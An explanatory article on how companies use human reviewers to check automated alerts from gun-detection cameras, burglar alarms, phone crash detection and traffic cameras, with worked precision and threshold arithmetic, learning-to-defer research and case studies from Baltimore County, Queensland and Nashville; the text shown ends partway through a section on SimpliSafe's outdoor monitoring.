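# Human review of automated security-camera alerts and other machine perception in deployed products

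## What human review of machine alerts is and why companies pay for it

Human review of machine alerts means paying a person to check what software has flagged before anyone acts on it. It is common in products that watch or listen for rare events, such as guns on school cameras, intruders on building sites, gunshots, or drivers holding phones. The software monitors continuously, a job that would take far more people than any customer could afford. The person reviews only what the software flags, and decides whether an alarm should sound, police should come, or an authority should issue a fine.

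### From camera to police car

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a security camera at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, filmed 16-year-old Taki Allen eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, searches ordinary security footage for firearms, and it flagged the object in Allen's hand as a possible gun. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff look at each flagged image and pass it to school security personnel if they think it deserves attention. The school district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and they notify police only if they validate it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

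Omnilert's staff forwarded the Kenwood image, and the district's staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived 19 minutes after the first alert.

The same few parts recur in almost every product of this kind:

- The detector is the software that examines video, sound or other sensor data and flags possible events.
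- An alert is a flagged event sent to a reviewer, before anyone outside the review desk acts on it.
- The reviewer is the person who confirms or rejects an alert.
- The review desk is the staffed operation where reviewers work. The vendor, the customer or a third party may run it. Baltimore County has two in a row, one at Omnilert and one at the school district.
- A dispatched alarm is an alert that a reviewer has confirmed and passed to police, site staff or the customer. The response is whatever those people then do. At Kenwood, police responded to an alert that the second desk had already rejected.

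Another set of terms describes how well the parts work:

- A false positive is an alert or alarm with no real event behind it.
- A miss is a real event that the detector did not flag or the reviewer rejected.
- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system catches.
- Precision is the share of alerts, or of dispatched alarms, that are real events.
- The base rate is how often the real event occurs among everything the detector examines.
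- The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alert.
- The override rate is the share of machine classifications that reviewers reverse.
- The review rate is the share of all machine decisions that a person checks. It is usually tiny, because a decision that nothing is happening goes to nobody.

### Why rare events swamp a good detector

Suppose a school system has 1,000 cameras and its detector examines a picture from each one about every nine seconds, or roughly 10 million pictures a day. If it wrongly reports a gun in only one in a million of the pictures that contain none, it will still raise about 10 false alerts a day, or 3,650 a year. If a real gun appears once a year and the detector catches it, only one of that year's 3,651 alerts is real, a precision of about 0.03 percent.

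The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-positive rate is the share of empty pictures that the detector flags. In the example it is one in a million, while the base rate is one in 3.65 billion, so the detector raises thousands of false alerts for a single real gun. Raising sensitivity would barely improve precision, because there is only one gun to catch. For even half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than three thousand, to one in 3.65 billion. A buyer who hears that a detector is "99.99 percent accurate" therefore also needs to know how many pictures it examines in a day and how often the event happens.

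A person can review ten pictures a day in a few minutes. If the reviewer correctly rejects 999 of every 1,000 false alerts, about four false alarms a year would still be dispatched. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. An image that looks enough like a gun to trigger the software may well look like one to a person, as the Kenwood image evidently did to Omnilert's staff.

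Real data show the same effect with a more frequent event. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* followed 23 people at elevated risk of falling, who carried phones for a total of 2,070 days. The software classified 14.9 million movements and detected 27 of the 37 falls, a sensitivity of 73 percent. It raised one false alarm every 46 days, or about 45 in total, roughly three errors per million movements. Precision was 37.5 percent. This detector made about three times as many errors per examination as the imaginary gun detector, but its precision was more than a thousand times higher because someone in the group fell about once in every 56 days of wear. Stumbles accounted for 42 percent of the false alarms, so the errors were not random.

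Baltimore County's figures come from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated after the Kenwood incident. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to police. So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed police. These figures are a fair measure of how much sorting people did, but not of how often the software was wrong, since some of the forwarded alerts that didn't need police showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

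### Burglar alarms and verified response

Police had dealt with unreviewed alerts for several decades before companies added gun detection to cameras. A conventional burglar alarm signals a monitoring company when a door contact opens or a motion sensor trips. The company telephones the owner, and if nobody answers, or the person who answers gives the wrong code, it calls the police without anyone having looked at the building.

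Sampson (2011), in *False Burglar Alarms*, a US Department of Justice guide for police, reports that 94 to 98 percent of alarm calls are false, and more in some places. In Dallas, 2.8 percent of 62,000 alarm calls in 2004 were valid. In Salt Lake City, 0.3 percent of alarm calls in 1999 resulted from crime. US police answered about 36 million alarm activations in 2002 at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion, or $50 each. A false alarm typically occupied two officers for 20 minutes. The proportion of false alarms has barely changed since. Seattle had about 13,000 burglar-alarm calls in 2023, and a crime was confirmed in fewer than 4 percent of them, according to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* page.

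Cities first tried fines. Under most ordinances, the first three or four false alarms in a year were free, and the charges rose after that. Sampson judged the results weak because early reductions tended not to last, some cities collected only about 60 percent of what owners owed, and Dallas spent more than $650,000 in one year running its scheme. Los Angeles did better by combining higher fines with a rule that, after two false alarms in 12 months, police would come only to a verified alarm. Alarm calls there fell by about half. Fines remain popular. Halifax, in Canada, had about 5,200 false security and fire alarms in 2025, and from September 2026 it charges for the first one. The fee is $300 for commercial properties and larger residential buildings and $50 for smaller homes, as Haligonia's *No more warnings* reports.

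Other cities refused to send officers without evidence. Under a policy called verified response, the alarm company must confirm that a break-in is happening before it calls the police, usually by sending a guard or looking through a camera. Alarms that a person sets off deliberately, such as panic buttons, are exempt. Sampson found that verified response typically cut alarm calls by around 90 percent, compared with 25 to 40 percent for requiring the company to try two telephone numbers. Salt Lake City adopted the policy in 2000 and gained the equivalent of five full-time officers. By 2011, between 20 and 25 US cities had adopted it.

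How well human review filtered out false alarms depended heavily on the kind of evidence the operator had. Some companies let an operator listen to live sound from the building, but police forces that checked those calls found that 80 to 96 percent were still false, because the sound did not give the operator enough information.

Since 1 October 2024, Seattle police have answered burglar-alarm calls only when there is audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness. The City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* page attributes the change to depleted resources and the "very low probability" that a sensor signal alone means a crime. In *Seattle Adopts Verified Alarm Response, Raising Alarm Industry & Public Safety Concerns* (Bosch, 2024), a spokesman for the Security Industry Alarm Coalition objected that 85 percent of alarm users have no false alarms in a given year, and that about 60,000 blameless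 customers would have to pay for upgrades. He wanted the rule to apply only to customers with repeated false alarms.

That complaint about who pays is reasonable, but it doesn't change the odds that a dispatcher is handling a false alarm. A signal from a customer with a clean record is still far more likely to be caused by the owner, an employee or a worn-out sensor than by a burglar. False alarms can also come from many customers rather than a few careless ones. Sampson cites a study of one Midwestern capital where 70 percent of permit holders had one or two false alarm calls.

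### Crash calls from phones

Apple tried the same thing on a larger scale in autumn 2022, when it introduced Crash Detection on the iPhone 14 and new Apple Watches. If the device detects what seems to be a severe car crash and the owner does not respond within 20 seconds, it automatically calls emergency services (MacRumors, 2023). The owner is the only reviewer, and may not notice the countdown while skiing in thick gloves or riding a roller coaster.

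An Ohio emergency centre received 12 such calls from riders at one amusement park between 18 September and 9 October 2022, according to the University of Cincinnati news item *WCPO* (2022). The numbers were much higher in ski season. Eastman, in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, reported that the 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. KUNC (2023) found that Pitkin County, also in Colorado, was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day from its four ski areas. AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection false positives are now a problem in Japan* reports that a fire department in the Nagano mountains received 919 emergency calls in about five weeks, of which 134, or about one in seven, were false, most of them from the same feature.

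Emergency centres were in effect reviewing Apple's crash alerts. Summit County's two call-takers checked every notification, first by calling the phone back. If nobody answered, ski patrol went to the coordinates. The centre's interim director told Eastman that the volume was "desensitizing us a little bit", an effect that staff hours don't measure. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reports that an official in Cook County, Minnesota, where one dispatcher works at a time, put the lost staff time at nearly 30 hours.

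Apple released a software update in November 2022 to address the problem, BGR reported, but the worst months in Colorado and most of the Japanese calls came after it. The company later told Entrepreneur that updates had reduced the rate of mistaken detections and that more updates were coming. The rate per fall could have dropped while total calls rose, because the number of skiers carrying the new phones probably grew through the winter. An undated page from a Colorado-area fire authority would not settle whether the rate dropped, and neither would another season's call totals without a count of the phones on the slopes.

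### Why companies pay for reviewers

The plainest reason for human review is that sending police to a false alarm can harm people. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the Kenwood students' complaint, which alleges that eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran at four boys, forced them to their knees and handcuffed them. Allen was in therapy a month later, according to The Baltimore Banner. A vendor whose software called police on every alert would risk scenes like this daily. Better detectors would make them rarer and so weaken this reason for review, but only slowly. Each mistake would do as much harm as before, and the gun detector in the example above would have to cut its false alerts about a thousandfold to do as well alone as it does with a careful reviewer.

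Whether police respond also depends partly on written rules. Seattle bills alarm companies for false alarms. Under its municipal code, a call generally counts as false if officers find no evidence of a crime, unless someone at or near the premises, or someone who had viewed video from them, asked for police or confirmed the need. A company that let software request police without human review would lose that protection, however accurate the software was. Police can also decline to respond for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In November 2026, Sacramento police did not respond to a real restaurant burglary because the alarm permit had expired, according to CBS News' *Expired alarm permit leads to no police response during Sacramento restaurant burglary* (2026).

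These rules have given vendors a selling point. Six weeks after Seattle's change, the camera-monitoring company Deep Sentinel published *Seattle Police Will No Longer Respond to Most Home Alarms* (2024), which offers customers a way to "guarantee a response" through human verification. Omnilert (2023) listed human verification among its product's attractions when it announced the Baltimore County contract. ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its analysts "take care of the false positives" so that a customer can treat every alert as a real threat. These marketing claims are evidence of what customers want, not of how often they get it. With better detectors, vendors would still promise few false alarms, but they might stop paying people to review alerts if software alone could keep that promise.

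Reviewers also produce training data. Each image they judge becomes a labelled example that engineers can use to correct the detector's mistakes, and ZeroEyes stores detection images partly to improve its AI. Because reviewers see only what the detector flagged, their verdicts provide a good deal of information about false positives and very little about guns the detector missed. This reason for review should fade sooner than the others, since each further picture of an umbrella mistaken for a gun improves the detector less than the last, although new buildings and cameras will keep producing unfamiliar mistakes. Customers may also stop using a detector before it improves. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a weapons detector called Wi-AI, but switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school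 disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

Liability is a reason for human review that automation is less likely to remove. The Kenwood students are suing Omnilert over a false alarm, and a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing it over an alleged miss. No court has established either set of allegations. According to Matthews, Omnilert says its system worked as designed at Kenwood by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. That defence depends on having a human reviewer. Review can also create liability, because a plaintiff can point to a reviewer's decision to reject an alert about a real gun. Sampson found that some alarm companies ignored the two-call rule because they feared being sued if they delayed a call during a crime.

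Another reason companies pay for human review is that many false alarms begin with a sensor that worked correctly, so even a detector that never misread an image would not prevent them. A motion detector may correctly sense somebody in the hallway who turns out to be the owner, or a camera may show a replica shaped exactly like a pistol. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* describes a Czech monitoring centre for older people where 4,109 of 4,409 alarms came from someone pressing a button, which left almost no room for detection errors. Only 16.6 percent of all the alarms needed the centre to intervene, and 55.3 percent were accidental. To tell these apart, the centre needs information that the signal does not carry, such as who the person is, what they meant to do, and whether they are all right. Software may learn to ask for this information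 too, but better recognition of guns, falls or intruders will not supply it.

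## Setting the detector and dividing the work with reviewers

A company that employs reviewers can set its detector to a lower threshold, which catches more guns but also flags more umbrellas. If alerts go straight to the police, each extra umbrella may bring officers to a school, but a reviewer can dismiss most of them in a few seconds.

ZeroEyes openly prioritizes catching weapons over avoiding false positives because, it says, its analysts filter them out. The number of false alerts is therefore a poor way to compare its detector with one that another vendor has tuned to run unattended.

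### What a looser threshold costs

Moving the threshold only changes how a detector's mistakes divide between false alerts and misses. Making the detector better at telling guns from umbrellas takes better software, training data or pictures. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that a strict threshold doesn't solve the problem of rare events, even for very sensitive detectors.

Catching a larger share of guns can greatly increase the number of false alerts. Suppose the detector in the imaginary school system described earlier, with 10 million pictures and 10 false alerts a day, now catches 90 percent of guns. Suppose also that the scores of pictures with and without guns follow two bell curves of equal width. A stricter threshold that caught 80 percent of guns would raise about one false alert a day. A looser threshold would raise about 57 a day if it caught 95 percent of guns, and about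 1,040 if it caught 99 percent.

Real scores don't follow such tidy curves, so a vendor has to measure the trade-off on its customers' footage. Still, catching the last few guns usually adds the most false alarms. Those guns tend to be small, blurred or half hidden, and a detector sensitive enough to flag them will also flag many other small, blurred objects.

### Two checks in series

A review desk puts the detector and the reviewer in series, meaning that an event must pass both before anyone acts on it. Two formulas describe the result:

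total sensitivity = detector's sensitivity × share of flagged real events that the reviewer accepts

total false-positive rate = detector's false-positive rate × share of false alerts that the reviewer passes

Suppose the reviewer accepts 95 percent of the real guns the detector flags and passes one false alert in 1,000. Total sensitivity is then 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. Of every 1,000 guns, the detector misses 100 and the reviewer rejects another 45. As before, about four false alarms a year get through.

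If one gun appears a year, review raises precision from about 0.025 percent to about 19 percent, so police would still find no gun on about four out of five calls.

The reviewer mistakenly dismisses some real guns, but a strict threshold would miss more. To produce only four false alarms a year without a reviewer, the same detector would need a threshold so strict that it caught only about half of all guns. The table shows the results for the detector and reviewer at four thresholds, assuming that the reviewer performs equally well at each.

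| Guns the detector flags | False alerts a day | Guns caught after review | False alarms dispatched a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 76% | fewer than 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 85.5% | 4 |
| 95% | 57 | 90% | 21 |
| 99% | 1,040 | 94% | 380 |

In the bottom row, the police get a false alarm every day even though the reviewer correctly rejects 999 of every 1,000 false alerts. Human review makes a loose detector threshold workable only if the detector doesn't produce too many false alerts.

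Adding a second reviewer can either catch more guns or reduce false alarms, depending on how the two verdicts are combined. If both reviewers must accept an alert, total sensitivity at the original threshold falls to 81 percent and false alarms almost disappear. If one acceptance is enough, sensitivity rises to nearly 90 percent and false alarms roughly double. No rule can raise sensitivity above 90 percent at that threshold, because the reviewers never see the guns that the detector misses.

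### Objects that fool both

The formulas hold whenever the reviewers' rates are measured on the alerts that the detector sends. A vendor that measures its reviewers on other pictures, such as a random selection of school footage, can multiply the rates only if the reviewers' errors are independent of the detector's, and the Kenwood image suggests that they often aren't.

Suppose 99 percent of the false alerts are ordinary clutter, of which the reviewer passes one in 1,000 as before. The other 1 percent are close look-alikes, such as replica pistols, and the reviewer passes half of them. The overall pass rate is the average across the two groups, weighted by their size:

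0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.006

That is six times the original rate and produces about 22 false alarms a year instead of four. If look-alikes make up 10 percent of the false alerts, the total is about 186 a year. Nearly all of these false alarms come from the look-alikes, so a reviewer's record on ordinary clutter is a poor guide to how many false alarms will reach the police.

Overlapping errors do less harm when the gun is real. If the detector and the reviewer both struggle with the same dim or distant guns, the detector has already missed many of the guns the reviewer would have rejected. A reviewer who would recognise 90 percent of all guns might therefore accept 95 percent of the flagged ones.

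A high score from the detector does not rule out a look-alike. The Kenwood students' complaint alleges that the software flagged the crisp packet with 90 percent confidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). Even if the allegation is right, that score would mean a 90 percent chance of a gun only if nine in ten objects with the same score, on cameras like those at Kenwood, turned out to be guns. Because real guns are so rare in schools, a score developed on a collection of gun pictures could greatly overstate the chance.

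### Setting the threshold to suit the reviewer

In principle, a vendor should send a picture for review whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × a × B > c + (1 − p) × e × H

Here p is the probability that the picture shows a gun, a is the share of real guns the reviewer accepts, and B is the harm prevented by catching a gun. The cost of one review is c, the share of false alerts the reviewer accepts is e, and the harm a false alarm does is H.

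Suppose, with invented values, that B is $10 million, H is $5,000 and c is $1, and that the reviewer is the one from the example. Review is then worthwhile for any picture with at least a one in 1.6 million chance of showing a gun. If alerts went straight to the police, the chance would have to be at least about one in 2,000. Using the reviewer therefore justifies a threshold about 800 times lower.

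Most of that advantage disappears with close look-alikes. If the reviewer passes half of them along, the chance of a gun has to reach about one in 3,800 before an alert is worthwhile. A vendor would do well to keep its detector strict about objects that fool people and loose about objects that people dismiss at a glance.

The calculation treats the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but it may depend on how many alerts arrive. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, examined this problem for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who checks the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modelled the person and the machine as two observers with noisy, partly overlapping information. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the machine alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed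 that this threshold does not give the best results for the machine and the person together.

In Sorkin and Woods's model, performance depended heavily on how the machine's threshold interacted with the person's way of monitoring. A poor combination could limit the system to a narrow range of detection and error rates, even if its parts were good. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could greatly improve performance by setting the machine according to the operator's workload.

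In the table above, moving from 10 false alerts a day to 1,040 raises total sensitivity from 85.5 to 94 percent if the reviewer stays equally careful. If the extra work causes the reviewer to accept only 86 percent of flagged guns instead of 95 percent, the entire gain is lost. Sorkin and Woods analyzed the problem mathematically and didn't test reviewers at work, so their results can't be used to predict how quickly a particular team's accuracy would fall. A vendor can find out by changing the threshold and measuring the reviewers' accuracy again.

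A detector can also show the reviewer how likely an event is, which makes the threshold less of an all-or-nothing choice. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this with people who performed a tracking task while judging whether a four-number display contained a signal. A simulated monitor alerted them to how likely a signal was. The graded warnings could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. The equivalent at a review desk would be to put the highest-scoring alerts at the front of the queue. The experiment is less informative about whether reviewers should see the score while they judge a picture, when a high number might sway them.

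### Learning when to defer to a person

Computer scientists have developed ways for software to learn which cases it should hand over. In the older approach, rejection learning, a program may decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, when it is too unsure. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work from as early as 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Rejection learning considers only how unsure the program is, not whether the person who receives the case will do any better.

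*Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed training the program to make the whole system accurate, taking the person's mistakes into account, and called this learning to defer. Suppose a program is right about 60 percent of dark pictures and reviewers are right about half of them. Rejection learning would send the dark pictures to the reviewers because the program is unsure, but a program that had learned to defer would keep them because the reviewers are wrong more often.

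If all mistakes are equally bad and review is free, the best rule is simple. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets it out as follows:

defer if the probability that the person is right > the probability that the model's best answer is right

Each case should go to whichever is more likely to be right about it, the model or a reviewer. Suppose reviewers judge 85 percent of similar pictures correctly. If the model is 70 percent sure that an object is a phone, a reviewer should decide. If the model is 97 percent sure, and its confidence is trustworthy, it should decide alone. Under this rule, reviewers usually handle only a small fraction of cases.

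A person can outperform even a very good model by using information the model lacks. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that an expert may have information that privacy rules keep from the software. A school's security staff may likewise know that the drama club is rehearsing with replica rifles. Mozannar and Sontag's method trains one function to classify the case and, together with it, another to select whether the classifier or the expert should answer.

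*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analysed the benefit of training a model to make up for people's weaknesses instead of minimising its own average error. For a gun detector, that would mean concentrating training on the look-alikes that fool reviewers, even if the detector then raised more false alerts about umbrellas.

A program that learns to defer may confirm or dismiss a picture on its own, but the software behind a typical review desk may only dismiss one. A person still checks the picture even if the software assigns a 99.9 percent probability to a gun. The consequences of a mistaken police call and the vendor's legal position might justify that rule, though accuracy alone would not.

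The methods also need data that desks rarely collect. To learn when people do better than the software, a vendor needs reviewers' verdicts on a sample of all pictures, including ones the detector would normally dismiss. Charusaie and colleagues designed ways to choose the examples so that training needs as few human verdicts as possible. The vendor would have to keep the sample up to date, because reviewers gain experience, get tired and leave. Researchers have begun to address this problem. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), for example, deals with experts whose accuracy changes over time.

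### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

The Australian state of Queensland has published unusually complete figures for a chain of this kind. Its roadside cameras photograph every passing vehicle, and software inside each camera checks for drivers holding phones and for drivers or front-seat passengers who are unbelted or wearing their seatbelts incorrectly. The state began using the system, developed by the company Acusensus, in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*.

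If the software finds a possible offence, a reviewer at the vendor checks a picture cropped to hide irrelevant details and protect people's identities. If the reviewer accepts the case, it goes to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review it before the office issues a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the 2024 totals needed to calculate the rejection rates.

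| Stage | Cases examined | Cases passed on | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Vendor's reviewers | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 94.9% |
| Revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 16.8% |

About one in 1,800 machine assessments ended in a fine, as did about one in 24 of the cases the software flagged. On average, the vendor's reviewers examined about 7,400 cases a day and the revenue office examined about 370.

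These rates are approximate. The audit office rounded the totals, and the software can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so 208.4 million is not a count of vehicles. The number of fines includes some that the state later withdrew. A case that produced no fine was not necessarily a false positive. For example, Queensland exempts some people from wearing seatbelts for medical reasons, and a reviewer may reject a photograph too unclear to support a fine.

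The vendor's reviewers reversed about 95 percent of the software's positive classifications, largely because of the choice of threshold. The audit office explains that the high number of vendor reviews lets people check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. If the human decisions were right, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.2 percent of the assessments that showed no offence. By comparison, the imaginary gun detector flags one empty picture in a million. Queensland can use a far looser setting because a fine doesn't have to go out within seconds, and because a false alert has no consequences for the driver if a reviewer rejects it.

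The vendor's reviewers still let through about 23,000 cases that did not lead to fines. Without the revenue office's check, roughly one in six of the drivers or passengers whose cases passed that review might have received a fine the office would not have issued.

These figures don't show how many offences the system missed. The software dismissed about 205.7 million assessments. If one in 100,000 of those contained a real offence, the detector missed about 2,000 offences, and the chain caught roughly 98 percent of the total. If one in 1,000 did, the detector missed about 206,000, and the chain caught 36 percent. The published totals are consistent with both rates. The estimates also leave out any offences among the 2.6 million cases that the vendor's reviewers rejected.

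The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022) explains that the system deletes images relatively quickly once it has ruled out an offence. This protects drivers' privacy, but it also makes misses hard to find later because the images are gone. The vendor improves the software using reviewers' yes-or-no answers, which cover only the cases that the software flagged. Drivers whose phones it missed don't appear in that training data, so the software can keep making the same mistake.

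The transport department audits the software every week to check that its results agree with human assessments and meet accuracy standards. In February 2025, Michael Berkman, a member of parliament, asked for the false-positive and false-negative rates from the system's accuracy tests. The transport minister's answer, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), did not include either rate.

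The accuracy of the human checks is also uncertain. The 2022 assessment recommended a long-term analysis of quality-assurance staff's decisions, but the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) reports that nobody had done one. The state could estimate its misses by having people check a random sample of dismissed pictures before deletion.

### What the detector never flags

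On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing one student and wounding others before killing himself. The school had Omnilert's gun-detection software as part of a district-wide system that cost about $1 million, according to Musa in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. The software did not flag the pistol, so the reviewers received no alert to check.

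The district and Omnilert explain the miss differently. A district spokesman said the shooter was too far from the camera (Axios, *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*, 2025). Omnilert says the gun was never in view. The company said in a statement that the school was running Omnilert's software on about a quarter of its cameras (WPLN News, *He survived the Antioch High shooting*). Only one of those cameras was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The same camera triggered an alert when police arrived with their guns drawn, which Omnilert cites as proof that the system worked.

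The later alert shows that the software was running and could recognise a gun on that camera. It doesn't show whether the shooter's pistol was out of view or just too small in the picture. A looser threshold might have caught the pistol only if it was in the frame, and would have caused more false alerts everywhere else.

When an object is twice as far from the camera, it covers only a quarter as many pixels. ZeroEyes' rule of thumb for its detector is that a weapon must fill at least 0.1 percent of the picture. In a standard high-definition frame, that is about 2,070 pixels, or a patch of 45 by 46 pixels.

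The calculation for two checks in series therefore needs another factor:

total sensitivity = coverage × detector's sensitivity × share of flagged real events that the reviewer accepts

Coverage is the share of real guns that appear clearly enough on a camera running the software. If coverage is 50 percent, the detector and reviewer from the example would together catch about 43 percent of guns instead of 85.5 percent. Coverage depends on which cameras run the software, not just how many, since a camera at the main entrance may capture more than a camera in a storeroom. Concealment lowers coverage further. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that shooters often hide their weapons until just before using them.

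If a vendor tests its software only on pictures of visible guns, its sensitivity figure won't account for coverage. Coverage depends on decisions by several parties. Omnilert says the district chose where to run the software. According to Landymore, in *Under the Radar*, the injured student's lawsuit against Omnilert also names System Integrations, which installed and maintained the system. Since the shooting, the district has added Omnilert to more cameras and installed a different company's weapons scanners.

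More reviewers would not have helped at Antioch unless they had been watching the live cameras, and Omnilert maintains that even a person watching the cafeteria camera could not have seen the gun. When a detector misses something, a school needs another way to raise the alarm. Apalachee High School in Georgia had introduced panic buttons less than a week before a shooting there in September 2024, and Musa reports that they helped alert the authorities almost instantly.

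## Reviewing an alert: who looks, what they see and how they decide

After a detector flags something, a reviewer usually has between a few seconds and a minute to decide whether it is real. Companies differ in what they show the reviewer and which decisions the reviewer can make. ZeroEyes, the home-security company SimpliSafe and the gunshot-detection service ShotSpotter have each described their process in some detail.

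### ZeroEyes: a still picture and a few seconds

ZeroEyes employs its own reviewers at two centres, in Pennsylvania and Hawaii, which together cover all 24 hours. A still image reaches a reviewer's screen about a second after the detector finds a possible gun on a customer's camera, according to the company's chief operating officer, Rob Huberty (Ileto, 2026, *Conshohocken-based ZeroEyes uses AI to detect weapons and prevent violence nationwide*). A coloured box surrounds the suspicious object. The reviewer enlarges the image, which ZeroEyes says takes less than a second, and then either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the alert as a false positive.

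In a 2026 leaflet, ZeroEyes says the reviewer checks whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and whether anyone nearby is at risk, using other camera angles if there are any. A technician who demonstrated the screen for Ileto described the decision more simply, as "gun or no gun". According to Metro Philadelphia, whose reporter visited the Pennsylvania desk, the reviewer could also tell the customer about a lesser problem, such as a student pointing a phone like a gun, without notifying the police.

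A person's behaviour on camera can also mislead a reviewer. A Florida school locked down in December 2025 after a ZeroEyes alert about a pupil in military costume who was holding a clarinet like a rifle, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025).

ZeroEyes advertises a time of three to five seconds, but it applies that figure to different parts of the process. In its description of the operations centre, the figure is the time from verification to notification, while in the leaflet it is the time needed to verify an alert. A company news release published by Police Magazine, *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026), measures it from detection until the alert goes out to police and local security. This last claim is the most ambitious because it covers the reviewer's decision and the transmission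 before and after it.

All three are best cases, worded "as fast as" or "as little as". ZeroEyes also warns that a customer's own network often limits the speed. A buyer would learn more from the median time and the time taken by the slowest tenth of alerts, since the pictures hardest to judge probably take the longest.

Reviewers look at many images, very few of which show a real gun. ZeroEyes tells applicants in a job advertisement to expect hundreds to thousands of still images in a ten-hour shift. A reviewer who looked at 2,000 would have 18 seconds for each, assuming no breaks or other duties. According to the news release, the company confirmed just over 1,000 guns between 2023 and January 2026. That is about one a day across the whole company, so most reviewers must finish most shifts without seeing a real gun.

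Few of the guns reviewers see belong to attackers. Huberty told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*ZeroEyes raises $53 million, employs over 150*) that more than 1,000 incidents had led to a few dozen arrests, and that none had involved plans for a mass shooting. Some of the people, including police officers, were carrying guns legally. A reviewer who correctly identifies a gun therefore still has to work out whether it is a threat.

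ZeroEyes promotes its reviewers' military and police backgrounds, though its descriptions vary. The operations-centre description says that veterans and former police officers review every detection. ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection* says only that "many" reviewers have such backgrounds. The job advertisement lists military, police, emergency dispatch or call-centre experience as preferred.

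ZeroEyes' *Second Watch* argues that military service teaches people to stay calm and to act decisively on limited information. Veterans may also know more about what guns look like. But most of the job is staying alert through many images of harmless objects, such as umbrellas, and neither advantage obviously helps with that. To show that veterans do the job better, ZeroEyes would need to test them and other recruits on the same images.

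### SimpliSafe: live video and a conversation

SimpliSafe's Active Guard Outdoor Protection connects a reviewer to whoever is outside a customer's house. Most people the detector finds have a good reason to be there, so the software first compares each face with the "familiar faces" the customer has saved. If it finds a match, the reviewer takes no action. If it doesn't, SimpliSafe says the reviewer compares the person with the saved faces and steps in if necessary.

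In under 30 seconds, the reviewer receives live video and a description of the event written by generative AI, according to Tom's Guide's *I went hands-on with SimpliSafe's new AI outdoor monitoring service*. The screen can also mark a person in red as a potential threat, but the reviewer makes the final decision, according to Techlicious. In its marketing, SimpliSafe says the reviewer also assesses the situation and reacts within 30 seconds.

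The reviewer can talk to the visitor through the camera, sound a siren, flash a spotlight, call the homeowner or request police. At the launch demonstration, a reviewer asked the Tom's Guide writer for a name and the reason for the visit. When a SimpliSafe executive yanked the door handle, the reviewer warned him that the camera was recording him and that police were on their way, and a 90-decibel siren went off. The company staged the event in a Manhattan loft, so it showed how the equipment works but not how well reviewers judge real strangers.

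Talking to visitors also helps the reviewer gather evidence. A delivery driver can explain which parcel he is bringing, and a thief may run away. A ZeroEyes reviewer has to choose between dispatching and dismissing from what the cameras show, whereas a SimpliSafe reviewer can question the person first and call the police later. Questioning takes time, but the delay matters less when someone is loitering by a garage than when someone has drawn a gun.

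The face filter saves reviewers a lot of work, but it closes cases without a human decision. If the software mistakes a burglar for the customer's brother, no reviewer will intervene. A correct match can also be dangerous, for example if the customer has not removed a violent former partner from the list. SimpliSafe doesn't offer automatic face matching where the law doesn't permit it, which presumably leaves the comparison to the reviewer.

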